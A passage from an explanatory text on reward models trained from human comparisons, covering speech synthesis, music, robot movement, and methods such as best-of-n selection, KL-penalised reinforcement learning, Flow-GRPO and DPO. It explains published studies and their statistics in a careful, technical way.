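| SpeechJudge | 83.0% | 58.5% |
| UniSRM | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| REAL | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 79.8% | 67.6% |

The reward models' advantage over general models disappears on the subtle pairs. With only 207 pairs, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance, but SpeechJudge's fall from 83% to 58% is much too large for that. Every model also did worse than the people in the panel, who matched the majority at least 70% of the time on every pair because of how the researchers chose the pairs. (As in the Japanese speech test, this way of counting makes people look slightly too good.)

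REAL was better at comparing whole synthesisers. It ranked the four in the same order as people did, although it underestimated one's win rate by 15 points and overestimated another's by 13.

GSRM learned from ratings of single recordings rather than comparisons between them. Shen and colleagues collected 31,000 expert ratings on a five-point scale. The main collection has 6,579 dialogues averaging 49 seconds, with about seven raters for each. Raters scored how human the speech sounded and more specific qualities such as intonation, pacing and whether the emotion fitted the conversation.

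To teach the model to explain its scores, Shen and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and length of every vowel. GPT-4o turned these measurements into a written log of strengths and problems, then wrote an explanation linking the log to the human ratings. An audio language model with 7 billion weights learned to produce the log, the explanation and the ratings from the sound alone. Because its answers vary, the researchers average the ratings from 16 answers for each recording.

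GSRM's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.40 on new dialogues from the same synthesiser and at 0.47 on dialogues from a different system. The best network that predicted the rating directly reached 0.38 and 0.24, so the written analysis helped mainly with the unfamiliar system. Leaving pitch out of the analysis lowered the correlation on that system by more than 0.12, and leaving out the log lowered it by about 0.08.

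Shen and colleagues describe GSRM as close to human consistency, because the averages of two random halves of the raters had a correlation of only 0.53. But they compared GSRM with the average of all the raters, which is more reliable than either half. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the full average has a reliability of 2 × 0.533 / 1.533 = 0.695. The highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is the square root of that, or 0.83, and GSRM is still far below it.

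Even so, after Meta's researchers used GSRM to train a speech model, people found the new version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the old version more natural in 12%.

The fourth model, VoiceJudge, learned from the most human comparisons, about 100,000. Li, Hu and colleagues built it (*M5-TTS*, 2026) to test a small speech synthesiser without recruiting listeners for every experiment. It starts from a network that learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings. A Transformer, a type of network that can weigh different moments of a recording against each other, turns those features into a score. VoiceJudge can score naturalness and expressiveness separately.

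VoiceJudge ranked the new synthesiser above an older one in about 85% of 311 pairs. This result is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues report only "good agreement" with people and give no accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### Short faults in long recordings

Images can all be resized to the same shape, but recordings vary in length. A common solution is to cut the sound into short frames, compute a list of features for each one and average the lists. Reddy Naini and colleagues did this with one list for every 20 milliseconds of speech.

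When a network scores a recording by averaging the scores of its frames, a short fault can be hidden. Suppose a mispronounced word lasts 0.4 seconds and lowers the score of each frame it fills by 5 points. In a 10-second recording, the word fills 20 of 500 frames, so the average falls by only 0.2. The model then predicts that 55% of people would prefer a version without the fault, though nearly everyone might. In a 2-second recording, the same word lowers the average by 1, and the prediction rises to 73%. The effect is less extreme in real networks because each frame's features also contain information about the sounds around it.

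Each of the newer models has a way to track short events. VoiceJudge's Transformer can give more weight to the frames that matter. GSRM describes individual vowels in its log. REAL receives a time marker every 2 seconds to track its position in the recording. Removing the markers lowered REAL's accuracy by about 1.5 points on both tests, but that is only six of the 400 clear pairs and three of the 207 subtle ones. Markers every second helped less, perhaps because they broke up the sound too much.

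A reward model also has to separate qualities that can change independently, such as the speaker's voice, emotion and timing. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,175 pairs of recordings. The model had to pick which clip better matched a given speaking style, speed, age or gender, or which stressed a particular word. For every quality except speed, it could also answer "tie".

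People were right 79% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models tested, was right 62% of the time. SpeechJudge was right 34% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. It was trained on naturalness and evidently did not learn to judge these other qualities, so a project focused on emotion or emphasis needs comparisons of that specific quality.

Gemini had trouble mainly with ties. When only one of two clips stressed the right word, it chose that clip 82% of the time. When neither did, it labelled the pair a tie only 19% of the time, compared with 76% for people. A model that always picks a winner will reward one of two equally bad recordings.

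### Hearing one recording or two

A reward model that takes both recordings as input can detect that one speaker paused too long before a word by comparing that point in each recording, whereas a model that takes only one has to assess the pause from what it has learned about speech. Using both recordings should therefore help most when the words are the same and the differences are small.

Jeon and colleagues found some support for the second condition. When both clips contained the same words, Gemini judged speaking style correctly 84% of the time. When the words differed, its accuracy fell to 37%, while people's accuracy barely changed. The meaning of the words seems to have influenced Gemini's judgment of the voice. However, none of these studies trained a one-recording model and a two-recording model on the same comparisons, so we don't know how much accuracy the second recording adds.

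SpeechJudge favored the second clip in Jeon's test. Its average accuracy was 29 points higher when the correct clip came second than when it came first. This bias may be smaller for naturalness, the quality SpeechJudge learned to judge, because a model that can't detect the relevant difference has little besides clip order to base its choice on.

When Li and colleagues swapped the order of the recordings, VoiceJudge changed its preferred synthesiser in 23 of the 311 pairs. It gives each recording its own score, but the new synthesiser's average score was 0.32 when its recordings came first in the pair and 0.26 when they came second. VoiceJudge's scores must therefore depend on the order or on the other recording, unlike those of a Siamese RankNet, which gives a recording the same score whatever it is paired with.

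The simplest fix is to run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. For VoiceJudge, this gives the new synthesiser 255 wins, 33 losses and 23 ties. But it doubles the computation, and the amount of computation was already the main drawback of comparing pairs when training an image generator. For 24 recordings of a sentence, comparing every pair in both orders takes 5,520 runs with the ten votes per verdict that Jeon and colleagues used for SpeechJudge. GSRM needs 384 runs, even with its 16 answers per recording.

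As with images, single scores are therefore more practical for training, and slower models are more practical for checking close cases, as long as people have tested both on the kind of speech the generator produces.

### Music

Music has even less data than speech. Only four of the 30 papers in the review by Broukhim and colleagues are about music. One of them, a 2010 study that ranks songs by emotion, found that more accurate rating predictions did not mean that people were happier with the resulting ranking.

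Automatic measures of generated music have the same weakness. A network called MuLan can measure how well music fits a text description, but in work on MusicRL, a music generator trained on human preferences, the MuLan score fell as listeners' ratings rose.

Some researchers make the pairs themselves instead of asking people to compare examples. ReaLchords, which plays chords to accompany a melody, learned partly from a network that distinguishes real combinations of melody and chords from random ones. Random combinations are easy to produce, but Broukhim and colleagues point out that some sound fine, while others are so bad that the network learns little from rejecting them. Such pairs are better for teaching a model basic harmony than for teaching it to choose between two good accompaniments.

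Tastes in music differ so much that they limit how accurately a reward model can predict human comparisons. Raters agreed on only about 60% of the comparisons for MusicRL. If this means that two people chose the same piece about 60% of the time, then by the earlier formula, the highest possible accuracy on single votes is between 60% and 72%. A music reward model with 65% accuracy could therefore be excellent or mediocre, and only repeated votes on the same pairs would show which it is.

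## Reward models for robot movement

A rater can watch two short clips of a robot and say which is better. Reinforcement learning needs more detailed feedback, because the robot takes many actions a second and training has to identify which ones helped. A reward model for movement therefore has to turn a choice between two clips into a number for every step.

### From clips to steps

The usual solution is addition. The network gives each step a reward, using what the robot sensed and did at that moment, and the clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The logistic rule then works as before:

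P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B.

Suppose two clips of a walking robot have four steps each, and the robot stumbles at the end of clip B. The network currently gives these rewards:

| Step | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The difference is 0.8, so the network predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater chooses A, every step in A gets an upward push of 0.31 and every step in B gets a downward push of 0.31, including B's first step, which may have been good. One answer doesn't identify which step the rater disliked. Over many comparisons, however, good steps appear in both winning and losing clips, so their pushes partly cancel, while stumbles appear mostly in losing clips.

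The rule assumes that raters don't care when something happens within a clip, and that a good step can make up for a bad one. It doesn't fit a rater who thinks no number of good steps makes up for a fall.

Comparisons between equally long clips also can't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same number to every reward raises both clips' sums by the same amount. This does no harm when ranking pictures for one prompt, but it can reverse a robot's task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every reward, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. In their tests on simple grid maps, learning failed catastrophically until they added a workaround. Making every attempt last the same number of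 steps also avoids the problem, because the extra points are then the same whatever the robot does.

### Training a robot with 700 comparisons

Researchers had learned rewards from human comparisons before 2017, but only for fairly simple behaviour. Some had asked people to compare whole attempts, which took roughly ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human time enough to make the method practical for deep reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT later used the same basic method for language models.

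The system runs the three steps of RLHF in a continuous loop. The policy learns to increase the sum of the predicted rewards while raters compare clips of its recent movements and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds. Raters could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the system dropped the pair. An answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so 700 comparisons took roughly an hour or less. Shorter clips saved little time. Longer clips taught the model more per answer but less per frame, and single frames would have required many more comparisons.

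Collecting comparisons throughout training matters because a policy can develop behaviour that its raters have never seen. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Nobody had compared rallies like that, so the reward model hadn't learned to give them low scores.

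On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched those trained on the programmed reward. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also had a program make comparisons using the programmed reward. People's comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. However, each result from human comparisons came from a single run, and one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the tasks.

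Seven Atari games were harder. The policies learned a lot in most games with 5,500 human comparisons, but in Q\*bert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

The simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, and the simulator had no programmed reward for the backflip. Another simulated robot took 800 comparisons to learn to run on one leg. The researchers, who knew exactly what behavior they wanted, made all these comparisons themselves.

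### When people beat the programmed reward

People's judgments worked better than the programmed reward in two cases. The first involved a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned significantly better from the raters' answers. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

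The second was Enduro, a racing game in which the player overtakes other cars. A policy that starts by moving at random rarely overtakes anything, so it has few points to learn from. Raters preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so the policy could start learning much earlier. It outperformed a policy trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own points, although a different algorithm did about as well without human help.

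With a reward model trained on 1,400 of the program's answers, the simulated robots did slightly better on average than with the programmed reward those answers came from. Christiano and colleagues suggest this happened because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

### Allowing for mistakes

The reward in these experiments was the average output of an ensemble of networks, with the outputs put on the same scale first. Each network trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The system held back about 37% of the data for each network and adjusted the training to keep the loss on that data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would suggest that the network was memorising its clips.

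The assumed 10% rate of random answers also changes the predictions. If the logistic rule gives a probability P, the model predicts

0.9 × P + 0.05.

The prediction therefore always stays between 5% and 95%, which greatly reduces the influence of wrong clicks. Suppose the network scores A 5 points below B and the rater picks A. Under the ordinary loss, the push on each score is 0.99, nearly the maximum. With the assumed error rate, it is only 0.11, because the answer is probably a mistake under this model. When A is just 0.8 points behind, the push falls much less, from 0.69 to 0.59.

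The drawback is that when the model is confidently wrong about a pair, it learns slowly from a rater who is right, because it can't distinguish a correction from a wrong click. The 10% is also a fixed guess, so a project that repeats questions could estimate its own raters' error rate and use that instead.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions differed most. They call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

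### Reward earned or promise shown

The Enduro raters gave credit for closing in on a car, but the game gives points only for passing it. They seem to have judged what was likely to happen after a clip as well as what happened in it. This is a problem for the addition rule, which assumes that people compare only the reward earned during the clips.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the objection with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost points by the end of its clip, so the addition rule predicts that people prefer the first clip, but most people would surely choose the second.

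They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value at the start − (rewards in the clip + value at the end),

where the value of a situation is the most reward the robot could still earn from it. Take the robot that loses 1 point per step, and start it five steps from its goal, where the value is −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it earns −2 and ends with a value of −3, so its regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, it also earns −2 but ends with a value of −7, so its regret is 4. The addition rule predicts a 50–50 split between these clips. The regret rule predicts that 98% of people choose the first.

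To see which rule fits people's choices, the researchers taught workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site the rules of a delivery game played on a grid, then had them compare short routes. Regret predicted the choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better driving. The workers knew the rules and could see the map, so they could fairly easily spot a wasted move, but raters watching an unfamiliar robot may not know what the best action would have been.

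Knox and colleagues also prove that enough answers based on regret can always be used to identify the best behaviour, while answers based on earned reward sometimes can't. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal chances, and the alternative is a safe 0. The gamble is worth taking because it gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose half a point on average. A rater who judges outcomes and never makes a mistake ranks the win first, the safe choice second and the loss last in both cases, so their answers can't show whether to gamble. Some randomness in the answers would help, because how often the rater preferred one outcome to another would show how far apart the two were in value.

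### Replies to the objection

The mistake may do little damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret and engineers treat the learned numbers as ordinary rewards. A perfect fit then gives 0 to every best action and a negative number to every other action. A robot that maximises the sum still behaves correctly, and it gets a useful signal at every step instead of waiting for points. This would be consistent with the good results in Enduro. The unknown constant is still a danger, because if the fit happens to add 1 to every step, the robot gains by delaying the end of the task.

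A second approach is to change how people judge. Besides rewording the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried two stronger methods in their delivery game. In the first, they displayed either the points earned in each clip or its regret, without telling people to use the number. About 40 people saw each version, and another 42 saw no number. Seeing either number significantly shifted people's choices towards the matching rule, and the reward functions learned from those choices usually produced near-optimal driving more often. A real project can't use this method, because calculating either number requires already knowing the reward.

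In the second experiment, they taught people to calculate either regret or earned points and practise using it, with ten people per group. Choices again moved significantly towards the rule. Training people on regret led to better reward functions, but training them on earned points didn't, even though their answers matched the rule better.

The regret training also transferred poorly to a new task. People who had learned a rule in the delivery game then compared clips of a spaceship travelling to Earth. Those taught to add up points still did so more than untrained people, but those taught regret followed it no more closely than untrained people and reported more trouble concentrating. So people can learn to judge by regret, but this may be too tiring to rely on for a new task.

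A third option is to compare complete attempts that start from the same situation. If actions have predictable results and both attempts run to the end, the two rules make identical predictions, because no further reward can be earned after that point. However, people have to watch for longer, and each answer has to cover many more steps. The two rules hardly differ for a language model that gives a single response.

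### Using order in time instead of raters

Recordings of some tasks already contain something like a preference. For example, a person searching for a good view usually has a better one at the end of the recording than at the start.

In *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) used pairwise image comparisons to train a robot to find a lump. They hid a blob of Blu Tack about 3 cm long in a soft container of ultrasound gel. A person guided the robot's arm by hand through ten searches, watching only the ultrasound screen. A program sampled 50,000 pairs of the recorded images and labelled the later image in each pair as the better one. The network was effectively a Siamese RankNet, though the researchers did not call it that.

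Many of these labels must be wrong, since a search has setbacks. The network can tolerate these errors because its input is only the image, not the time it was taken. If a blurred image appears both early and late in the searches, some comparisons raise its score and others lower it. Clear views of the lump appear mostly late, so most comparisons raise their scores.

This works only if the network can't infer the time from the image. One version learned scores that simply rose throughout each search, probably by picking up irrelevant details of the images. Training the network to reconstruct the images as well largely prevented this.

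The researchers also collected 5,000 human comparisons, but used them only to check the scores. The network's ranking of the images matched people's rankings more closely than the alternatives' rankings did. One alternative, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that whatever appears often in a demonstration is desirable. This assumption is a bad one for searches, because much of a search is spent looking where the target isn't. In a simulated grid world, the two methods scored about the same when the demonstrator went straight to the target (9.5 and 9.6 points). When the demonstrator had to search first, learning from time order scored 7.4 points and the alternative scored 3.3.

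The robot then searched for the lump by itself using Bayesian optimisation, the method also used to find Nikola's faces. In 15 trials with each reward, it found the lump far more reliably with the one learned from time order. With that reward, its final images scored 0.25 on average on a scale built from the human comparisons, against 0.12 with the other reward. They were still noisier than images taken by people, partly because the robot couldn't spread the gel.

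Labels based on order in time need no human judgement, but they can show only progress towards a goal, so they can't teach a robot to prefer a gentle scan to a rough one that reaches the same view.

### Robometer and a million recordings

Robometer, released in 2026, combines order in time with comparisons. This vision-language model takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robots, along with videos of people doing tasks.

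The progress loss uses successful demonstrations. If a demonstration has eight frames, the target is 1/8 at the first frame, 4/8 at the fourth and 1 at the last. The network assigns a probability to each of ten levels of progress, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the target. These targets don't work for failed attempts, because a robot that drops a cup halfway through hasn't made steady progress.

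The preference loss applies to those attempts. The network takes two videos as input and predicts which one carries out the instruction better, and the loss is the cross-entropy between its prediction and the correct answer. Both videos always have eight frames, so the network can't base its prediction on their length. A third loss trains the network to detect when the task is finished.

Nobody compared any videos for this. Three automatic rules produced the answers:

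- For two attempts at the same task, a success beats a failure, and more progress beats less.
- For two videos of different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of 0.
- For a successful video and a copy that runs partly backwards, the original wins.

People contributed their judgment indirectly. They supplied many of the demonstrations, and some collections included scores for partial progress. The researchers also checked ten recordings from each source to see when the task ended, because operators sometimes kept recording afterward.

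Robometer also differs from a Siamese RankNet by using separate parts of its network for preferences and rewards. One part predicts the preference from both videos together, and the other estimates progress in a single video, which gives the robot's reward. The comparisons therefore improve the reward only through the features that both parts share.

That still makes a large difference. The table shows results on 976 recordings from three institutions that supplied no training data. The first measure is the correlation between estimated progress and time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's tau for ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

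| Training | Progress over time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The network trained only on progress labels learned how successful attempts unfold, but not to give failed attempts lower scores. Evaluating it only by the first measure would have hidden this problem almost completely.

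The researchers then used Robometer's rewards to train a real robot arm. People only had to put the objects back. In about 45 minutes, the arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%. It reached 55% with RoboReward, an earlier reward model that scores videos from 1 to 5. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which trained the arm to repeat the mistake. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

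Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 85% is 17 successes and 55% is 11. That gap could be due to chance, but the gap on the longer task and the improvement over the starting policy are too large for chance to explain.

Robometer can't measure forces, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls. Its training also contains almost nothing about style. All three rules concern whether the robot did the task, so Robometer has little basis for choosing between two successful movements.

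### Correcting scores with comparisons

RoboReward's 1–5 scores have the usual weakness of ratings, even though an AI model assigns them. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score robot videos and compare them in pairs, and to do the same with answers to questions about the videos. In 20% of the pairs, the scores contradicted the comparison, so a network trained on both gets conflicting training signals.

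The solution is to trust the comparisons and change the scores as little as possible until they no longer contradict the comparisons. Suppose four videos have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, the fourth, the first and the third. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The corrected scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5. This tie counts as consistent, even though the comparisons rank one of the two videos above the other.

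The correction removes every reversal by design, so the fall from 20% to zero doesn't show that the new scores are right. Wang and colleagues prove that if the order from the comparisons is correct, the adjusted scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the originals. If the order is wrong, the error spreads to the scores. The method also requires comparisons without cycles. Fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle, partly because no group had more than three items, and experts corrected those by hand.

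Training a model on data with corrected scores made it more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Its scores agreed with its own comparisons 72% of the time, up from 65% with the uncorrected data. Its overall accuracy on 7,030 examples labelled by people rose from 77.1% to 78.0%.

The study gives some support for trusting comparisons. On 1,000 test examples, the model's comparisons correlated with people's judgments at 0.55, while its scores correlated at only 0.42. The other models tested showed the same pattern. But nobody has used the corrected model to train a physical robot. In the closest test, the model guided the generation of robot videos, and people preferred these to videos guided by RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons.

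### Judging how a movement looks

Human raters are most useful when several movements complete the task but one of them looks wrong. This happens often when a humanoid robot copies a person's recorded movements. The standard measure is the average error in the robot's joint angles, which can be low even when its feet slide across the floor.

In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model, HumanScore, to detect such faults. Four control systems made a simulated humanoid copy the same movements, and six doctoral researchers in robotics compared the results in 6,000 pairs of clips, mostly 5 seconds long. The researchers first checked whether either robot fell or failed to complete the movement. If neither did, they considered jitter, foot sliding, consistency of walking and naturalness, in that order. Mirroring each clip from left to right doubled the number of training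 pairs without adding new judgments.

HumanScore uses data from the simulator rather than video. Its input for each frame is 539 numbers, including the forces on the feet and the pose the robot should be copying. A Transformer combines the frames into one score. Training uses the usual loss for pairwise comparisons, with a target of 0.5 when the rater found the clips similar.

On clips of new movements, HumanScore agreed with the rater's choice 90.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for joint-angle error and 84.1% for the best of the other simple measures. Its agreement improved steadily as it was given more of each clip, from one second up to five, because sliding and drifting take time to show. It did worse without the data on foot contact, mainly on movements such as kneeling and rolling.

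Each pair got only one vote, so Liu and colleagues couldn't measure how often raters agreed. By the earlier formula, HumanScore could reach its 90.8% accuracy on single votes only if two raters would agree on at least 83% of the pairs. That is high for a judgment of movement, and the ordered checklist probably helped. But HumanScore may therefore have learned the checklist more than what ordinary viewers like.

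HumanScore isn't ready to train a robot. It gives one score for up to 5 seconds of movement, which doesn't show which step was at fault, and a real robot may not be able to measure everything the simulator provides. Its training clips also all came from one simulated robot and four control systems. Liu and colleagues use it only for evaluation and warn that a policy trained to raise the score could learn to exploit its flaws.

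## Using the score to change what the system produces

Once a reward model can score a generator's outputs, engineers can improve them without changing the generator, by discarding the worse ones or searching for better settings. They can also use the score to change the generator's weights. This improves every later output without extra computation, but it also trains any flaws in the score into the generator.

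### Keeping the best of several outputs

The simplest method is best-of-n selection. The generator makes *n* outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution and measure quality perfectly, the average gain over a single output is:

| Outputs | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
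| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

On average, the best of 16 outputs is better than about 94% of what the generator produces. Going from 16 outputs to 64 takes four times as much work and improves the best output by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The gains are smaller when the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

The gain also depends on how much the outputs vary. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 16 scores 0.88 above average, and raters should prefer it to an average output about 71% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, that rises to 97%. If every output has the same fault, selection can't remove it.

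Selection is also an easy way to test a new reward model. If raters don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 outputs to a random one, training the generator on the score probably won't help either.

### Searching the control settings

Some generators have a few settings that determine the output. Yang and colleagues, for example, used Bayesian optimisation to search for motor commands that gave an android better faces. This kind of search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, whereas best-of-n draws each output independently.

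The search produces one good setting, which is enough for an android that needs one happy face but not for an image generator, which would need a new search for every prompt.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. The usual goal is to maximise

average score − β × KL(new generator, starting generator).

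The second term is the KL penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, we take outputs of the new generator, divide each one's new probability by its starting probability, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. For an output that has become ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3. The number β sets how heavily we penalize moving away from the starting generator.

Suppose an android's generator makes a plain smile 90% of the time and a warm smile 10% of the time, and the warm smile scores 2 points higher. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

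| β | Share of warm smiles |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

Without the penalty, the system stops producing the plain smile, even though a gap of 2 points means that 12% of raters prefer it. The scale of the scores matters here because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β.

Best-of-n selection also changes the distribution of outputs that people receive. For the best of 16, the KL divergence from the original distribution is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. If scores are normally distributed, this selection raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations. An ideal generator trained with the penalty gets the same gain at a divergence of 1.77²/2, or about 1.56. So training shouldn't be expected to produce much better outputs than selection at the same divergence. Its main advantage is that each output takes one run of the generator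 instead of 16.

### Audio tokens as actions

MusicLM, a music generator from Google, writes a clip as a sequence of audio tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of sound codes. In reinforcement learning, each choice of the next token is an action, and the policy is the set of probabilities for that choice, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The reward model scores the clip when it is finished.

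Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained MusicLM this way in *MusicRL*. A second network predicts the reward. Training makes all of a clip's token choices more likely if the actual reward is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. As with robot clips, it takes many clips to show which choices helped.

The comparisons came from users of a public web app, who typed a prompt, heard two 20-second clips and could give one a trophy. The researchers gave them no instructions on how to choose, because they wanted to capture users' overall taste. After dropping pairs in which the user hadn't listened to both clips, Cideron and colleagues were left with 300,000 comparisons.

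The reward model predicted 60% of users' held-out choices. It had to start from MusicLM's weights, since a version trained from scratch did no better than guessing. On 156 pairs, the research team also matched the users' choices only 60% of the time, so the model's low accuracy probably reflects differences in taste.

In the final test, three experienced listeners per prompt rated clips from two generators on 101 prompts, and the higher-rated clip won. Excluding ties, the generator trained on user comparisons beat the original MusicLM 74% of the time. A reward model that is right on only 60% of pairs can therefore still improve a generator a lot.

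A generator trained on two automatic scores, one for matching the prompt and one for sound quality, beat MusicLM 83% of the time. Training first on the automatic scores and then on the user comparisons gave the best result, 87%.

The listeners were told to consider the prompt and the sound quality, which are what the automatic scores measure, so the 83% doesn't show that automatic scores are better than human comparisons. The app's users seem to have cared about other things. They preferred the clip that better matched the prompt only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better predicted sound quality 53.3% of the time. The two trained generators did about equally well when compared directly.

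### Denoising steps as actions

For a diffusion model, each denoising step is an action. The state is the prompt, the current noisy image and the number of steps left. At each step the policy chooses a slightly cleaner image, and the reward model scores the image after the last step.

Many newer image generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise determines the picture. No later step involves a random choice, so training has no probabilities to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding a little noise at every step and correcting the rest of the step so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, and training can move the centre towards steps that led to good images. This also makes the KL penalty easy to compute, because for each step it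 is the squared distance between the old and new centres, divided by twice the variance of the added noise.

Training works in groups:

1. The generator makes 24 images for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. Each score has the group's average subtracted and is divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.
4. Every denoising step behind an above-average image becomes more likely, and every step behind a below-average one becomes less likely. A limit on each update keeps a few images from changing the generator too much.

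*CANDOR* (2026) points out that scores then matter only for comparing images for the same prompt. The unknown constant that a RankNet can add to each prompt's scores therefore doesn't affect these comparisons.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, which raised its average PickScore on test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. If people's choices followed PickScore exactly, they would prefer the trained model's images to the original model's about 83% of the time. The researchers checked the results only with other scoring networks, not with human raters.

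Removing the KL penalty raised the average score slightly, to 23.41, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical images. PickScore can't detect this loss of variety because it scores one image at a time.

The penalty mattered even more when a program provided the reward by checking objects, colours and positions. The share of correct images rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty, but image quality, measured separately, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. Training with the penalty took longer to reach the same reward but produced better images, so stopping early isn't a substitute.

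Making so many images takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40. The images were visibly worse but still good enough to rank, and training ran more than four times as fast and ended with the same reward.

### Gradients straight from the reward model

Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's score, which is one number per image. Because the reward model is a neural network, we can also calculate how that score would change if any part of the image changed slightly. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 values, each with its own derivative. We can then use the chain rule to work back through the denoising steps and calculate how the score depends on the generator's weights.

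The small network from earlier scores a smile as 0.4 × mouth corners + 0.4 × brightness. If raising one of the generator's weights by 1 lifts the mouth corners by 3 and lowers the brightness by 1, the score rises by 0.4 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so training raises that weight. Reinforcement learning would have to generate many pictures to determine that raising the weight increases the score.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues described this approach in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), and Liu and colleagues list it among the five main ways to adapt image generators to human preferences.

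The method needs derivatives for every step between the weights and the score. An object count has no useful derivative because it jumps from 2 to 3, and nobody has derivatives for a real robot's contact with the floor. Choosing one audio token from a list also blocks derivatives, which is why Cideron and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the usual solution for generators that work this way. Passing derivatives back through 40 denoising steps also takes a lot of memory, although engineers can save some by going back through only the last few.

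The precision of the gradients also has a drawback. They point towards whatever raises the score fastest, which may be a faint pattern of pixels that no rater would care about.

### Training on the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, doesn't need a separate reward model. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech*, show how it follows from the KL penalty:

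1. As in the example of the smiles, the ideal generator gives an output *y* the probability new(*y*) = start(*y*) × e^(s(*y*)/β) / Z. Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1.
2. Solving for the score gives s(*y*) = β log(new(*y*)/start(*y*)) + β log Z.
3. Z is the same for both outputs in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract their scores:

s(A) − s(B) = β × [log(new(A)/start(A)) − log(new(B)/start(B))].

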